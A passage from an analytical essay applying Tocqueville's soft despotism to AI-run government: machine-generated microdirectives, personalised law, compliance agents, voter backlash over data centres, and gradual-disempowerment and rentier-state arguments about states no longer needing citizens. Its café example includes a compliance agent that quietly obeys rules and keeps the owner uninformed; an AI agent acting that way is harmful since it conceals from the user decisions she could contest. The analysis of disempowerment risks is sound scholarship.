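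This is close to Tocqueville's remark that people tolerate a chain if no particular person holds the other end. Crawford also explains what institutions gain. He borrows the law professor Philip Hamburger's idea that rulers are always tempted "to exert more power with less effort", and says they save the effort of persuading people. Institutions also avoid blame, because nobody has to take responsibility for a judgment made by an algorithm, particularly one that an outside vendor supplied. Crawford therefore expects them to want automated decisions most on the most contentious subjects. If he is right, they would adopt AI first for the decisions that people most need to argue about.

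Crawford also complains that algorithms cannot explain their decisions. A judge who rules against someone writes an opinion that the loser can read and attack, which makes the ruling something a free people can accept rather than a bare command. His point needs updating, because current AI systems can write a fluent opinion for every parking fine. Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, argue that an account of how a machine reached its output is still different from a reason on which somebody acted. A citizen might therefore receive better-written reasons than any clerk ever gave her, although nobody had acted on them. The absence of a human decision-maker would then be harder to notice than Crawford expected.

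Crawford, however, hopes his essay will explain "why so many people feel angry, put-upon, and powerless", and he treats populism as their response. The people he describes feel power acting on them but cannot tell who holds it, so they blame "the establishment". Unlike Elena, they would tell an interviewer that they were not in charge of their lives. This is a problem for anyone who cites Crawford as evidence that people would not notice a loss of control.

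Crawford explains how automated decisions can hide who is in charge. To hide that anyone is in charge at all, the decisions would have to stop bothering people. He quotes this kind of ambition from Google co-founder Larry Page, who wanted a search engine that gives people information "without you even having to ask". Public rules could come to work in a similar way through changes in three things: what rules cost, how specific they are and who complies with them.

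### Rules that cost almost nothing

In Tocqueville's France, officials had to write each rule by hand and visit shops in person to check whether their owners obeyed. Governments often wrote more rules than they could enforce, but the labor involved still limited how much they could regulate.

Rules accumulate even while drafting and checking them takes work. Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026), in *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, a white paper for the Computing Research Association, note that the Federal Register, where the United States government publishes its rules and related documents, now exceeds 100,000 pages a year. Agencies add new rules and rarely go back to remove old ones. Each rule looks modest by itself, but people have to comply with all of them. Agencies also suffer more for permitting something that turns out to be harmful than for blocking something useful. If AI made drafting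 and checking rules nearly effortless, it would remove the main limit on this process without changing the incentives behind it.

Easier enforcement could matter even more than easier drafting. Lawmakers have written many rules expecting officials to enforce them only occasionally and to overlook trivial breaches. Suppose a forgotten bylaw from the 1970s forbids shopkeepers to leave anything on the pavement. Once cameras can check every pavement every minute, the bylaw starts to bind every shopkeeper in practice, although nobody has voted for a change.

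Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, give two existing examples. Speed cameras send a fine to the owner of the car, who is presumed guilty unless he names another driver. Copyright holders use bots to search the internet for infringing material and send enormous numbers of takedown notices. Penney and Schneier fear that a body of law made this way would grow without end and that nobody could read it.

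If AI made rules easier to administer and nothing else changed, people would get many more fines and letters from the government. Everyone would notice, and they would probably be furious.

### Instructions for one person at a time

Lawmakers have traditionally chosen between rules and standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule. It is clear, but it is the same on an empty road in sunshine as on a crowded one in fog. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, adjusts to the conditions, but the driver may not learn what it required of her until a judge decides her case.

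Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, argue that AI will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. The legislature enacts a goal, and machines translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". When somebody faces a legal choice, the system sends her the command that fits, without any further action by a legislature or a court. These commands, called microdirectives, are specific instructions that a machine generates for one person in one situation. On a wet night, a driver's car might tell her to keep her speed to 48. Casey and Niblett expect microdirectives to become the dominant form of law, though they present this as a prediction rather than a recommendation.

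*Personalized Law* (Ben-Shahar and Porat, 2021) does recommend something similar, with the law fitted to the person as well as to the road. Courts now ask what a reasonable person would have done, but under this scheme each individual would have a "reasonable you" rule instead. *What Is Personalized Law?* (Ben-Shahar, 2022) gives examples. Dangerous drivers would have to drive more slowly or pay higher fines, and people who are poorer, less educated or more prone to error would get longer to withdraw from a contract. The age at which someone may buy alcohol could depend on a personal safety score.

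Such law could be fairer and more effective than current law, but it would be harder to argue about in public. Anyone can read a fixed speed limit, and a newspaper can campaign to change it. It is hard to imagine a campaign against a limit of 48 on one road on one wet night. The legislature in this example voted only to reduce road deaths, which hardly anyone opposes. Whoever built or tuned the system would have settled the disputed question of how much delay a saved life is worth.

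The instructions would also resemble help. Endicott and Yeung imagine people receiving them through an app they call a "legal satnav". Drivers follow a satnav for hours and don't usually feel governed by it, mainly because they chose the destination. A legal satnav would give instructions that serve the state's purposes in the same voice as instructions that serve the user's own.

Ben-Shahar, who supports personalised law, himself asks whether governments could "stealthily advance perverse policies" through personalised commands that are less transparent than general laws. He considers personalisation poorly suited to public and constitutional law, where individual rights have value to society as well as to the people who hold them.

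Endicott and Yeung raise a more basic objection, using the law of wills. When someone dies without a will, most legal systems divide the property by crude general rules. Other scholars have suggested using the person's data to predict how she would have wanted to divide it. Endicott and Yeung ask why, if the predictions are good enough, the state should let anyone write a will at all, since people forget to update their wills and a machine could keep its predictions up to date. They answer that the law of wills exists to let people decide what happens to their property, and that a system that merely satisfied their preferences would treat them as "capable of gratification but not of responsibility". People could get exactly what they wanted without having effective control, in the sense used earlier.

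They accept some personalisation. They see little wrong with letting a machine judge from someone's driving whether she is fit to drive, but they would not let a machine judge whether she is mature enough to vote.

People might notice microdirectives too. Penney and Schneier cite research, including Penney's own, in which personalised legal threats from an authority had strong chilling effects on what people were willing to say and do. Someone whose phone gave her legal instructions all day would see for herself that she was not free.

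### An agent that obeys for you

People might stop noticing the instructions if they no longer had to carry them out themselves. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that, on plausible forecasts, future AI systems will perform many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, writes about compliance costs vanishing. A citizen's AI agent could read each new requirement, check it against her records, make any necessary changes and file the proof.

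Early versions exist. Chaudhri and colleagues describe a European Union project to build a "Personal Regulation Assistant" and an American company, Symbium, that has encoded parts of California's permitting rules so that households can get approval for solar panels automatically. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* reports that several startups are automating core compliance tasks, but cautions that some of the costs of regulation might be hard to reduce through automation. For example, somebody still has to pay for a kitchen's ventilation fan even if an agent can file the form about it.

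If compliance became nearly free, governments would find it easier to make rules. Businesses and citizens mostly fight regulations because obeying them takes time and money, and their opposition sometimes stops rules that are bad for other reasons. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI tools can handle compliance with it. O'Keefe and Frazier have AI safety rules in mind, and for those this seems a sensible way to avoid burdening small firms too early. But if every new rule had such a trigger, each would take effect just when people no longer had a practical reason to read it.

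### A café under three systems

The following example, with invented numbers, illustrates how the three changes work together. A woman runs a café with a terrace in a town that regulates food safety, noise, staffing, waste and opening hours.

Under human inspectors, 200 rules apply to a café owner, but the inspectors check only about 40. She deals with the authorities 12 times a year, through visits, renewals and the occasional warning. One rule requires terraces to close at ten. After a neighbour complains, an inspector calls to say that she stayed open until half past. She tells him it was a birthday party, and he lets it go. He mentions that the owners of two other cafés in the street dislike the same rule, and she goes to see them.

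Then the town adopts AI enforcement, while she handles compliance herself. Because adding rules now takes little effort, 1,000 apply to her, and the system checks all of them through her till, her fridges and a microphone on the street. It sends her 1,500 microdirectives a year, about four a day. One evening she gets an instruction on her phone to clear the terrace by 9.20, and the next evening by 9.50. She has the right to appeal against each instruction, but an appeal takes an hour, she can spare about 30 hours a year, and the answer comes after the evening in question is over.

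Finally she buys an agent. The same 1,000 rules apply and the town's system issues the same 1,500 instructions, but the agent handles all but six, which would cost more than the spending limit she gave it. It stops offering late terrace tables on the booking page. It adds "clean the filter" to Thursday's job list, and she does not know whether the law requires this or the agent is only recommending it. In October she sees that the terrace earned less than last year and blames the weather.

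| In one year (invented numbers) | Human inspectors | AI enforcement, she complies by hand | AI enforcement, an agent complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that apply | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Demands on the café | 12 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Encounters she notices | 12 | 1,500 | 6 |
| Points at which she could object, in law | 12 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Points at which she could object, in practice | 12 | about 30 | 6 |

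With the agent, she notices half as many encounters as she did under the inspectors, although the town makes 125 times as many demands. If an interviewer asked, she would probably say the town had become easier to do business in. Her legal rights have grown, at least on paper. But she has lost the conversation with the inspector, and the meeting with the other owners that came about through him.

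The middle stage is very unpleasant, but it may not provoke a revolt, because an owner who gets four instructions a day can find relief much sooner by buying an agent than by organising a campaign. Each owner who buys one also leaves the rest with fewer allies. Tocqueville's citizens turned to the state because their neighbours were too weak to help them, and the café owner's reliance on a product weakens her ties to her neighbours in much the same way.

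The numbers could easily have been different, and the last column assumes that the agent keeps quiet. If it told her in October that early closing had cost her 4,000 euros and that 60 other cafés wanted to contest it, she would know more than the inspector ever told her. The technology allows either kind of agent, so the default setting matters a great deal. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes nudges as interventions that change what people do without changing the choices open to them, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension and lets them opt out. An agent that complies silently unless told otherwise would nudge owners towards not objecting. The paper recommends building AI that asks its users questions instead of steering them. A compliance agent could do that, though some owners would switch the questions off.

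### Would people accept unequal rules?

In Tocqueville's account, uniformity helped make the guardian's rules bearable. Cosmos Institute relies on the same idea when it writes that the new power "sits above everyone equally". Yet the institute also fears a power that treats people one at a time, and microdirectives would treat them differently. If the café owner must close at 9.20 on a night when the café across the road may serve until ten, she has a grievance that uniform rules would not have given her.

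One possible reply is that people would still be equal under the system, if not under its instructions. In *Law is Impersonal*, the Oxford law professor Timothy Endicott observes that if everyone had a personal law, the community would have perhaps one general rule, which gave force to whatever the machine commanded. Everyone would be equally subject to that rule. This makes the Cosmos essay's phrase defensible, but it seems unlikely to console someone stacking chairs while her rival pours wine.

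Ben-Shahar would tell her that she never had equal treatment. "Uniformity and equality under the law is a myth," he says in UChicago News' *Could personalized laws help create a more equal society?*. When the law gives everybody the same protections, educated and affluent people use them more than the people who need them most. People do accept some differences in treatment, such as higher income tax rates for richer neighbours. But Endicott points out that a graduated income tax is still a general rule. Everyone can look up the bands and work out what the neighbours would owe. He accepts fines that vary by income on a published scale, but objects to a tax demand that a system calculates from someone's spending habits by a method that nobody can follow.

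So a published scale can make unequal treatment acceptable. Without one, the inequality would be tolerable mainly to people who did not know about it, and they might well not know. Endicott retells a scene from Ben-Shahar and Porat's book in which a man called David finds a 97-dollar parking fine on his car. An acquaintance had mentioned paying 39 dollars in the same neighbourhood, so David realises that the acquaintance must earn much less than he does. David finds out only because the other man happened to mention his fine, and neither would have had anything to mention if their agents had paid the fines.

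*The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024), a comment on the same book, argues that uniform rules help people to detect injustice and protect minorities, while personalisation weakens legal activism and makes bad law difficult to remove. A bad uniform rule harms people with political connections as well as the immigrant family next door, and the well-connected will complain. If a hundred people each receive a slightly different bad instruction, they may never find out that they have the same complaint. The comment also notes that personalised law appeals intuitively to laypeople, and calls for research into how fair they think it is.

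The uniformity objection is therefore stronger for some rules than for others. Unequal closing times for cafés would quickly cause resentment, because people can see when a rival closes. But they can't see how often an inspector visits someone else, how long another family waits for a permit or how closely the tax office reads a neighbour's return. Some rules would have to stay uniform under any system. Endicott and Yeung point out, for example, that it would be absurd to let an algorithm decide which side of the road each person should drive on. A government that wanted to avoid resentment could keep its visible rules uniform and personalise the rest.

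### When losing the friction is a plain gain

A sceptic could accept nearly all of this and still ask what the café owner has to complain about, now that she no longer spends her Sundays on paperwork. Chaudhri and colleagues cite a model in which federal regulation slowed American economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year from 1980, leaving the economy some 4 trillion dollars smaller by 2012 than it would otherwise have been. Such models are rough, and economic growth doesn't measure much of what rules are meant to protect, such as clean air. But few people doubt that paperwork is expensive, or that it falls hardest on small firms, which have no legal department to handle it.

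Tocqueville's own chapter supports the sceptic here. If daily friction exhausts people, as he thought, an AI agent that removed it should leave them with more will for other things.

Cosmos Institute would answer that friction protects freedom. It uses Tocqueville's word "forms" for the pauses between wanting something and getting it, and says "the forms were the freedom". Its examples are the jury that must deliberate before anyone is punished and the debate that must come before a law. In both, citizens or their representatives decide something. A café owner who copies her fridge temperatures into a government form isn't deciding anything, so she loses no freedom when her AI agent does it. The argument about forms would apply if the agent also answered the council's consultation on terraces in her name, or if the council stopped holding consultations because agents had made everything run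 smoothly.

Another objection is that some people have had compliance agents for centuries. Rich families employ lawyers and accountants, and large companies have departments to deal with regulators. They rarely see a form, yet they don't seem to have become passive about tax or regulation, and they lobby harder than most. This is probably because their advisers tell them what each rule costs and what they might do about it, and the sums are large enough to be worth a fight. A café owner's agent might tell her the same things, but she could still overlook 1,500 small instructions that cost three euros each, even if the agent listed every one.

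The better argument for keeping some friction is that people complain when a rule is a nuisance, and legislators learn from the complaints which rules to look at again. Chaudhri and colleagues, who want far more automation, warn that applying it blindly may "entrench inefficiencies rather than reduce them", and say that one should first ask whether the rule itself needs reform. They think computers can help with that by searching all regulations for rules that are obsolete, duplicated or in conflict. Such a search would find two rules that contradict each other, but it would be less likely to find that early closing had spoiled a street's summer evenings, because nothing in the text of the rule is wrong.

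To answer the sceptic, those who think AI would hide the loss of control need cases, as well as evidence that people notice fewer rules, in which the rules still deprive people of something they care about after compliance has become effortless, as early closing deprives the café owner of her evening trade. They also need to show that the people affected would object if they knew. Researchers could test this by giving owners a full account of what their agents had done over a year and asking what they thought of it. Many might not mind, in which case the friction was probably pointless and removing it was a gain. If they objected and the council soon changed the rule, the agents had hidden a loss from them, but the owners had kept effective control. The view would be right about the cases in which owners objected and found that no official could explain or change the rule that the terrace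 had to close at 9.20.

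## The view that people would notice and resent rule by AI

The café owner's agent hid the rules from her, but the people Tocqueville described could see the rules they put up with. They consoled themselves that they had elected the government that made the rules, and that "the people at large" held the end of the chain. Some writers give reasons to think AI would remove this consolation. Nobody elects an AI system or mistakes it for the people. Citizens who had tolerated many small rules from an elected government might therefore resent the same rules if an AI wrote and enforced them, and say they were no longer in control.

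### Without an elected guardian

Tocqueville says that a citizen under an elected government imagines he obeys only himself, and that he also gets something back for the rights he gives up, because they serve the whole state and not just its head.

Both consolations look weaker if AI runs the administration. A woman who loses her housing benefit under a law her representatives passed can tell herself, with some effort, that she had a share in the decision. That is harder if she lost it because of how a foreign company trained its model. She may also suspect that what she gave up benefits the company, which charges the government for each decision.

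Crawford's point about authorless control depends on people seeing only a machine, but they also see the owners of the AI companies, who are few and extremely rich. Le Grand Continent's *Bernie Sanders : « Nous devons mettre l'IA en pause. IMMÉDIATEMENT »* (2026) quotes the American senator's warning against leaving humanity's future to a handful of tech oligarchs. Anyone who agrees with Sanders believes that, in Tocqueville's terms, a class of persons holds the chain.

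AI is also easy to blame. A politician who attacks the tax office risks losing the votes of its staff and their families, but an AI system has no vote or family to offend. When a decision goes wrong, the minister in charge also has a motive to blame the AI, and each time he does, he tells voters that their representatives did not make the decision.

### Nobody across the counter

Andrew Sorota, head of research at the Office of Eric Schmidt, argues that people want more from government than good decisions. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, an essay for the magazine Noema, he borrows an idea that Francis Fukuyama took from Hegel, that liberal democracy lasts because it satisfies people's need to be recognized as free and equal. A clerk who hears an applicant out and then refuses her has at least treated her as someone he owes an answer. If an AI system refuses her, there is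 "no accountable face on the other side of the counter". Sorota says better explanations would not help, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". The system cannot respect or disrespect anyone, so even a polite refusal gives her no recognition.

He thinks that a lack of recognition already feeds populism, and that AI would make this worse. People who have nobody to confront will turn to conspiracy theories and to demagogues who blame technocrats or ethnic minorities.

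This view is convincing for refusals that change someone's life, such as being denied a residence permit. It is weaker for most dealings with government, in which people want something routine, such as a parking permit, and would be glad not to deal with an official. Human officials often fail to give people recognition too. Someone who has queued for three hours to hear a bored clerk read out a paragraph may well prefer a machine that answers at midnight. A government could also keep human officials for serious cases, provided they had the power to change the decision. Sorota describes how that power can fade. The system's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule, and clerks seldom override it, partly because they have lost the skill to do so.

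Sorota's essay also contains much of the case against this view. He says citizens already live under a "paradigm of deference", in which they vote every few years and leave the rest to officials and experts, and that AI "slots neatly" into it. In the worse of the two futures he imagines, people are numb, and their votes "merely reshuffle the supervisory committee" above an automated state. Numbness and anger could exist in the same country if most people deferred to the system and only those it refused became angry. But the angry people would then be a minority, possibly a small one, and this is a weaker claim than saying that people's sense of control would collapse.

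### AI as an election issue

Most voters have not cared about governments' use of computers over the decades, but they may care about AI because people are already arguing about it. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, ten states had 41 measures about data centres on their ballots. Curi (2026), in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, reports that about two dozen measures to restrict or block building appeared to have passed on the initial returns. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after promising to keep a moratorium on construction until the state passed laws addressing the effects on water, electricity, air and property rights. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Ohio and Georgia had also taken a hard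 line on data centres.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counts 13 AI "boosters" among the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats. That count means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept theirs. Data centres were also the only one of five AI topics on which a member's party predicted the rating, so Republican losses were bound to look like losses for boosters. A Democratic consultant told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption". Voters were angry about electricity bills and tax breaks for rich companies, and the use of AI in public offices was hardly an issue. A permit system that runs on AI is harder to notice than an enormous building that needs water and power, because it looks to its users like any other website.

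Gregory Conti, a political theorist, argues in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (2026) that Americans mistrust AI because they have kept the "spirit of liberty". He thinks their various complaints express a "largely inarticulate intuition" that widespread AI and a free society do not go together. He contrasts them with the Chinese, who he says have not known freedom for some time and think better of AI. If he is right, people who now complain about their electricity bills would later object to AI in government for much the same reason.

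But almost any complaint would then count as evidence for the theory. Americans and Chinese also differ in what AI has done for them and in what their newspapers are allowed to print. A more informative test would be whether, among Americans who pay the same electricity bills, those who take part in local government mistrust AI the most. Conti himself observes that opponents of AI have mostly talked about its economic effects.

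In a closer case, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama made Diella, an AI-generated figure, a government minister in September 2025 and promised that this would eliminate corruption from public procurement. "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," Diella told parliament in a video, adding that it served the people who wrote the constitution. DW reports that right-wing opposition lawmakers walked out moments later. According to Channels TV, the opposition leader, Sali Berisha, asked "Who will control Diella?" and said that his party would go to the Constitutional Court. Judges were expected to decide on 2 June 2026 whether the appointment was constitutional, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up in the dock*.

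Diella's speech seems meant to supply the missing consolation by tracing the machine's authority back to the people. It did not persuade the opposition, but they had other grievances, including the conduct of that year's election. Their walkout is also poor evidence of what ordinary Albanians felt. Rama had chosen to make the AI conspicuous. If he had given the same system to the procurement office under a dull name, there would probably have been no walkout. Governments can largely choose how visible their AI is, and those that expect resentment can keep it out of public view.

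### "A short-lived monster"

Tocqueville did not expect the compromise between elections and guardianship to last. He had always considered a constitution that was republican at its head and absolute everywhere else "a short-lived monster". He expected the vices of the rulers and the ineptitude of the people to ruin it soon. The nation, tired of its representatives and of itself, would either create freer institutions or go back to lying "at the feet of a single master".

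France soon provided an example. In 1848 it gave all adult men the vote and kept its centralised administration. Voters chose Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte as president that December. Three years later he seized power, and in 1852 he became emperor after a plebiscite approved it. Soldiers arrested Tocqueville, his former foreign minister, along with other deputies who protested against the coup. The later history of France fits less well. The Third Republic governed through the same system of prefects for about seventy years, although it let most communes choose their own mayors.

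Tocqueville expected the state to collapse because badly chosen rulers would govern badly until everyone was sick of them. He did not expect the small rules to cause the collapse, so the passage gives less support than it seems to for the view that people would rebel against AI-administered rules.

AI could break this sequence. If pensions arrive and the drains work no matter who wins elections, voters can elect incompetent representatives for a long time without suffering much. A state run by competent AI systems might then last far longer than one run by prefects. But the frustrated voters Duvenaud expects would be tired of their representatives even if public services worked perfectly.

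### Freer institutions or a single master

In the following chapter, Tocqueville describes freer institutions that would keep the central government strong but give some of its administrative powers to local bodies temporarily made up of private citizens. People who resented AI-administered rules could ask for something similar, such as a panel of residents with the power to change how the town's system enforces closing times.

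They could also follow a leader who promised to punish the people behind the machines. In *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire*, published in Le Grand Continent, Matthew Botvinick (2026) argues that anger at AI could bring to power people who would make AI an instrument of absolute domination. Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and at the AI company Anthropic, is glad that Americans have begun to care about AI safety, and he wants federal legislation. But he thinks much of the debate has turned into indignation at symbols such as data centres or at the heads of AI companies. He says the dominant theme of the midterms was a government captured by a few corrupt oligarchs who impose their will on "real Americans". He heard it most clearly in speeches that Sanders and the right-wing populist Steve Bannon gave one after the other at a meeting in Washington in September 2026. He says that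 people who worry only about controlling the machines may forget to ask how they will control those who use the machines to govern them.

Botvinick writes in a personal capacity, but he works for one of the companies people are angry at, and the industry would gain if the public came to see that anger as dangerous. His argument should still be judged on its merits, and it has some support. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) describes AI companies and populist politicians as converging in their hostility to institutional constraints. If so, a leader who won office by attacking the companies might later find them useful partners.

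Such a leader would also inherit the administration. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different political regimes, finds that the features that help authoritarian rule do not depend on the type of regime. They include centralized personal data, gaps in oversight and overreliance on automation, and a system need not be especially advanced to help such rule. A democracy that had built such systems to pay benefits quickly would already have built much of what a despot would need.

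The midterms give only weak support to the gloomier prediction. Most of the winners Curi describes wanted moratoriums and legislation, which are the ordinary tools of a free government. Californians also appeared to be rejecting a wealth tax on billionaires, although the measure's opponents were well funded. Voters could act on their anger lawfully partly because it concerned something specific. A state can block a data centre, and a candidate can promise that it will. Someone angry that an AI system rejected her sister's benefit claim has no such measure to vote for, and she may be readier to follow a leader who gives her people to blame. If so, resentment of AI-administered rules is more likely than resentment of data centres to lead to rule by a single master, unless citizens have a recognised way to challenge and change the rules.

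### Would the vote still console people?

The argument that people would resent rule by AI because they did not elect it has an obvious weakness, since nobody elected the officials either. Tocqueville's citizens chose a government, which appointed officials to apply its rules. An AI system would replace those officials under the same ministers, so voters could still tell themselves that they chose the people who chose the system.

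This reply succeeds against the claim that people must stop feeling in control as soon as AI takes over the work. That feeling depends on being able to believe that their votes shape the rules, and people have long believed this even when the rules were administered by officials they never chose and could not name. Replacing those officials with AI seems unlikely to end that belief by itself.

The link can weaken in other ways. A parliamentary committee can summon an official and ask her why she acted, and a minister can dismiss her. In a chapter of the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bertsou and colleagues compare rule by human experts with decision-making by AI. As the handbook's overview (2026) summarises the chapter, both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make those decisions harder to understand, question and hold to account. Most voters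 never watch a committee hearing, so this loss of accountability might reduce their effective control for years before they felt any difference.

People would notice rule by AI sooner if ministers used the system as an excuse. Voters can still console themselves that they chose their rulers when a minister takes responsibility for a decision and says they can vote him out for it, even if he only signed what the system prepared. They lose that consolation if he says that the computer made a mistake and he could do nothing about it, even if he was free to overrule it. How much control people feel they have may therefore depend more on how politicians talk about AI than on how much they use it.

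### Disliking AI and using it anyway

People can also resent AI in general and accept every particular use of it. A woman might, without hypocrisy, vote for a moratorium on data centres because they raise her electricity bill and let an AI agent renew her driving licence because it saves her an hour. Sorota cites research from July 2025 in which people who saw an AI summary above their search results opened far fewer links. Some of these people presumably also tell pollsters that they distrust AI.

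Unlike the comparison with the civil service, this reply allows that people might feel less in control. The woman could honestly tell an interviewer that machines run too much of her life. But she would have no particular decision to complain about, and her dislike of AI would not slow its spread through the offices she deals with. Complaining about AI in general while steadily using it might satisfy people's wishes to be led and to stay free about as well as voting did for Tocqueville's contemporaries.

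The reply is persuasive for renewals, reminders and other services where the answer is nearly always yes. It is much less persuasive for decisions that take something away, because those give people who already dislike AI in general a specific grievance. Governments would also find it hard to limit AI to welcome decisions, because much of their work consists of refusals and inspections. An election fought over AI in a benefits office or a police force would be a far better test of whether people would resent rule by AI than one fought over data centres.

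### When noticing is not enough

In the longer version of their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer, "Not necessarily." They rely less on people being deceived than on the possibility that people see the problem clearly, act on it and still lose influence, because a remedy in one part of society can create a weakness in another.

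Suppose voters who are furious about lost jobs organise and elect a government that taxes AI companies heavily and pays everyone an income. The state used to depend on their taxes, but now they depend on its payments, so the government has gained leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The same can happen with culture, where a state that regulates AI-made news to protect its citizens gains power over what they know. If citizens respond by demanding more direct control of the state, any influence AI has had on their opinions will affect the state more. Strict limits on AI would also slow a country's growth, which gives companies a reason to evade them and leaves rival countries stronger. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

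Resentment is therefore not a safeguard in itself, though it may still achieve something. Kulveit and colleagues describe the influence of the economy, culture and the state on one another as "agnostic to human values", so it can help people as well as harm them. In Texas, economic and political pressures reinforced each other in voters' favour when complaints about electricity and water became a political demand that now threatens the data centre industry's plans. Curi reports that nearly two-thirds of the data centre capacity expected in 2028 could face delays in Texas and other states, although most analysts do not expect Democrats to block construction for good.

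The voters had this power because the companies still needed land, water and permission from people who could refuse. Voters had less power over the data centres expected in 2027, most of which were already under construction. A moratorium also doesn't affect the AI systems that a ministry already rents from a data centre elsewhere. To change those, angry citizens would need a government that could cancel the contract and still had officials who knew how to do the work.

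## The view that the state would stop needing its citizens

Governments have needed far more from their people than the data centre companies needed from voters in Texas, and Tocqueville takes this need for granted in his account of soft despotism. He compares a nation under tutelary power to a flock of "timid and industrious animals", with the government as its shepherd. Readers tend to remember that the animals are timid, but they are also industrious, and a government that lives off its people's work has a reason to provide for them.

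A. E. Snow, an anonymous writer who won a 2026 essay prize from the Cosmos Institute, argues that a tutelary state "still needs its subjects to work, vote, administer, and fight", so it can't let them become too childlike to run a railway or serve in an army. If AI can do these things, that limit disappears and "infantilization gives way to superfluity". Snow hopes that voluntary associations would then take over forming capable people. Others who start from the same premise expect the state to lose interest in people altogether. Soft despotism would then be a middle stage, with something harsher at the end.

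Tocqueville attributes the guardian's mildness to equality, which he says makes people's manners gentler. He never says that the guardian is mild because it needs its citizens. In his view, tyranny lacks opportunities where nobody has much wealth or power, and the general moderation restrains the ruler too. He allows that democratic governments might turn cruel in moments of great danger or agitation, but expects such moments to be rare and short.

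AI could weaken these reasons as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that very fast AI-driven growth could leave an even smaller fraction of people with an even larger fraction of the wealth. A society with a few immense fortunes would no longer have the equality that Tocqueville thought kept rulers moderate. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores a version of this in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

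### How mildness could end

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), gives the fullest account of the economic side. They argue that states and large companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and because they can affect who holds power, by voting or threatening revolt. Once AI can do nearly all work, the first reason disappears, which they call the "intelligence curse", and they expect the second to weaken with it.

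Suppose a reading programme costs a government 100 million euros a year, and its pupils will pay an extra 150 million in tax when they grow up. A finance minister who cared only about revenue would fund it. If nobody earned a wage, there would be no extra tax, and the government would not recover the 100 million. *The Intelligence Curse* uses this reasoning to answer people who say that parents will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but the state would have lost its financial reason to pay for schools.

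A government that no longer earned anything from its people could still fear them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that this fear would fade too if obedient AI replaced the people who put down uprisings. Drago and Laine draw a precedent from ancient warfare, when bronze was so scarce that a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield and the state. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and power and wealth then spread more widely. On this account, an automated army would shift power back towards a small elite.

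Governments also rely on most people obeying most rules without being forced, since no police force can watch everybody. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six AI systems already in use, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a police data platform in China. It notes that AI greatly reduces the labour mass surveillance requires. Officers still have to make the arrests, so none of these states can yet do without willing citizens, though they can manage with somewhat fewer.

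If all these needs disappeared, daily life might not change at first. Pensions would still arrive and the courts would still open, but every concession would now be optional. A minister would keep pensions up because she wanted to or because she feared the next election, no longer because a strike would empty the treasury. If money was short, or a rival state was building weapons faster, she could cut them with little harm to the state. The right to protest would be optional in the same way.

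The next step is from relative to absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. In the economic version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, this can happen without anyone being cruel. AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so food and housing become more expensive even as the economy grows. Entertainment might stay very cheap, because producing it takes mostly thinking, which would be cheap. Someone could then have any film she liked made for her but be unable to afford heating. Tocqueville's guardian, by contrast, looked after both comfort and pleasure.

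Kulveit and colleagues also describe a political version, in which AI systems write laws that suit other AI systems until people cannot follow the law without a machine's help. In the end, the state pursues its own survival and manages its people as an inconvenience. Past regimes did terrible things, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that they all relied on human beings, and that those that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. An automated state might survive even if it failed to meet those needs.

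The weakest step in the argument is from the state having no reason to help people to the state harming them. A state that no longer needs its citizens gains nothing by starving them unless it wants something they have, such as their land or electricity, more than it cares about them. Competition between states could create that motive. Without competition or some other use for the resources, an indifferent state might leave people alone.

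### States that live on oil

No state has yet drawn most of its revenue from AI, so the argument relies on the example of states funded by oil. Political scientists call these rentier states. Most of their income is rent that foreigners pay for a natural resource, and few citizens help produce it. If governments stop listening to people whose taxes they don't need, we should see it in these countries.

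Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He asked whether the value of a country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its score on a ten-point democracy scale five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the country's own earlier score. Oil lowered the score, by about 1.5 points for a state as dependent on it as Nigeria or Kuwait. Other minerals also lowered it, but exports of food and other crops did not. Farming employs many people and its profits go mostly to private owners, so a government in a farming country still has to deal with a large part of its population.

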